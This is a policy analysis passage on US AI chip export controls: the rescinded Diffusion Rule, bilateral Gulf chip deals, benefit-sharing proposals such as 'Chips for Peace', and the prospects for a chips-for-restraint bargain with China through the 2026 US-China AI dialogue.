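The cap for a middle-group country was 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. A government could get up to double its cap, or about 50,000 more H100s, if it committed to protecting all the chips in line with American security interests.

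The rule's offer did poorly against the three requirements. Many middle-group countries had been able to buy as many chips as they could afford, so the rule took away access and then offered to return part of it. BIS would have reviewed later caps every year, which would have made it hard to plan a data center that takes years to build and fill. The groups also looked arbitrary, because only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the favored list, although goods move freely among all of them.

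The European Commission complained that the AI chip export rule would hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status," according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily rely on American AI. Nvidia and AMD argued that it would push buyers toward China.

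In 2025 that last threat was mostly weak, since Huawei could not make enough chips for its own market, but it was a stronger argument against a policy intended to last for years. The Trump administration took it seriously enough to try to close off the alternative. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

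BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule 18 months later, in a rule published on November 19, 2026 that also added the new data-center controls, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS did not replace the tiers with another general offer to the middle-tier countries. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders would have been more than twice as large as the new limit on remote access, so the administration that called the rule burdensome has been stricter in this respect.

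### Deals with one country at a time

President Trump announced chip deals on a visit to the Gulf in the same week that his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. The largest was for a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. In November 2025, after months of negotiations over the licenses, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips each for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and G42, an Emirati company. If the chips are B300s, rated at about 54,000 TPP each, 35,000 of them come to 1.9 billion TPP. That is well over twice the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country, although the rule would have given approved companies separate limits.

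The licenses reportedly required the two countries to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The Commerce Department considered applying this approach generally. A February 2026 draft rule would have sorted buyers by the size of their projects.

| Size of project | Proposed conditions |
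|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips | Accelerated approval |
| Medium-sized | Advance permission, disclosure of business activities, inspections by American officials |
| 200,000 or more in one country | Negotiations between governments, security assurances, investment in American AI infrastructure |

The department withdrew the draft within weeks, and an American official told Reuters that it had never gone beyond an early stage. The inspections it proposed would have made chips harder to divert, whereas the compulsory investment would have raised the price of access without improving security. A state that pays for its chips this way may feel that it has bought them outright and owes the seller no further cooperation.

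Deals between two governments can reflect what each country can offer and how much it can be trusted. They are worse at assuring countries of continued supply, because a later administration can refuse the licenses they depend on. They also lead every country to compare its terms with its neighbor's, as in the nuclear trade. Poorer countries with no money to invest in American data centers have little to bargain with.

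The administration has also promoted exports of American AI. An executive order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting chips, data-center equipment, models and applications as a package. Groups of companies propose packages, and those the government selects can receive help from federal lenders. Exports must still comply with American controls. The program's stated aim is to reduce dependence on AI from adversaries, so buyers are mainly expected to choose American technology over Chinese. That could strengthen the controls indirectly, because a country that builds its data centers around American chips has more to lose if the United States cuts off supply.

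### Chips for Peace

In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a more deliberate bargain in his essay *Chips for Peace*. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments. The title echoes Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the plan resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty in combining shared benefits with controls. O'Keefe adds domestic regulation, which makes the terms easier to defend because the suppliers would restrain themselves as well as their customers.

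Members would have to decide what to share with excluded states. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, considers resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and money. Access to a model over the internet is the easiest of these to withdraw if the recipient misuses it. But a hospital system or tax office that runs on a foreign company's model could lose it suddenly. The ability to withdraw access makes the offer safer for the supplier but less reliable for the recipient.

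A chip bank modeled on the uranium bank in Kazakhstan would not solve this problem. Low-enriched uranium in a sealed cylinder is as useful after ten years as when it arrived, but stored chips would soon be outdated, and a country cut off from supplies needs guaranteed access to the next generation. Several governments could jointly guarantee access to data centers in different countries, which would at least prevent any one government from ending the supply alone.

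Other proposals rely more on exclusion. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that an international body certify countries whose AI regulation meets a common standard. Members would neither sell AI inputs to uncertified countries nor buy products containing AI from them. This plan resembles the ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with outsiders, and it works only if the members' market is large enough that no country wants to be excluded from it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide means of pausing the largest training runs and names the nuclear and chemical regimes as models. Its three kinds of intervention are limits built into hardware, tracking of chips and users, and regulation of sales and production. None of these is an inducement to join, although the nuclear and chemical regimes both had one.

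### What could be offered to China

China is the hardest case because it has the best chance of making its own supply. It would give up a great deal by accepting a lasting limit (C in the formula), and its estimate of p is low from experience, partly because of the reversals over the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that letting H20 sales resume was part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. China did not accept any limit on its AI development in return.

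The H200 has been a somewhat better test of how much Beijing values access. After the summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license and that there had been "a paucity of orders" while China built up its own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports his view that China is probably many years behind. If he is right, Chinese developers are giving up useful computing power so that their country depends less on an unreliable seller. Because China restricts imports, the orders do not show what the developers themselves would choose.

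China says the controls are illegitimate. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. After the November 2026 rule, its commerce ministry accused Washington of having "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," Global News reports. A foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, and described the talks with Washington as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

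China can also withhold materials and technology. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. In October 2026 China proposed export restrictions or bans on 23 AI technologies, ranging from large models to chip design, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Because China can impose controls itself, it is unlikely to accept the role that the nuclear treaty gave to states without nuclear weapons.

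Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place within the trade talks that September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. They scheduled the next round for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The American government, however, described the November talks as the first.

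The agenda is modest. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said beforehand he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. By his account, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on.

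No reported offer from the talks would give China chips in return for restraint. Bessent treats safety and competition separately so that the two countries can cooperate on safety while they compete. Beijing links them, and said that the November rule departed from the two leaders' consensus. Chris McGuire, a former American official who favors strict controls, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a bargain that would keep it in second place.

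Better chips alone would probably not change this. Washington would have to sell China something close to its best products, giving up much of the lead the controls are meant to protect, and Beijing would have to let foreign inspectors check how its companies used them. Equal limits on both countries' largest training runs would look fairer, as the chemical ban does. But Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and China could verify American restraint no more easily than the United States could verify China's.

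The United States could also offer China a place among the suppliers. China once denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a trick by the two superpowers, but it joined in 1992 and entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. By then it had its own weapons and nuclear industry, and the treaty recognized it as a nuclear power. A country that sells a dangerous technology has its own reasons to limit the number of buyers. If AI chips followed the same pattern, China might help to keep them from terrorists and unstable governments, but only after the United States had stopped trying to restrict China's own access.
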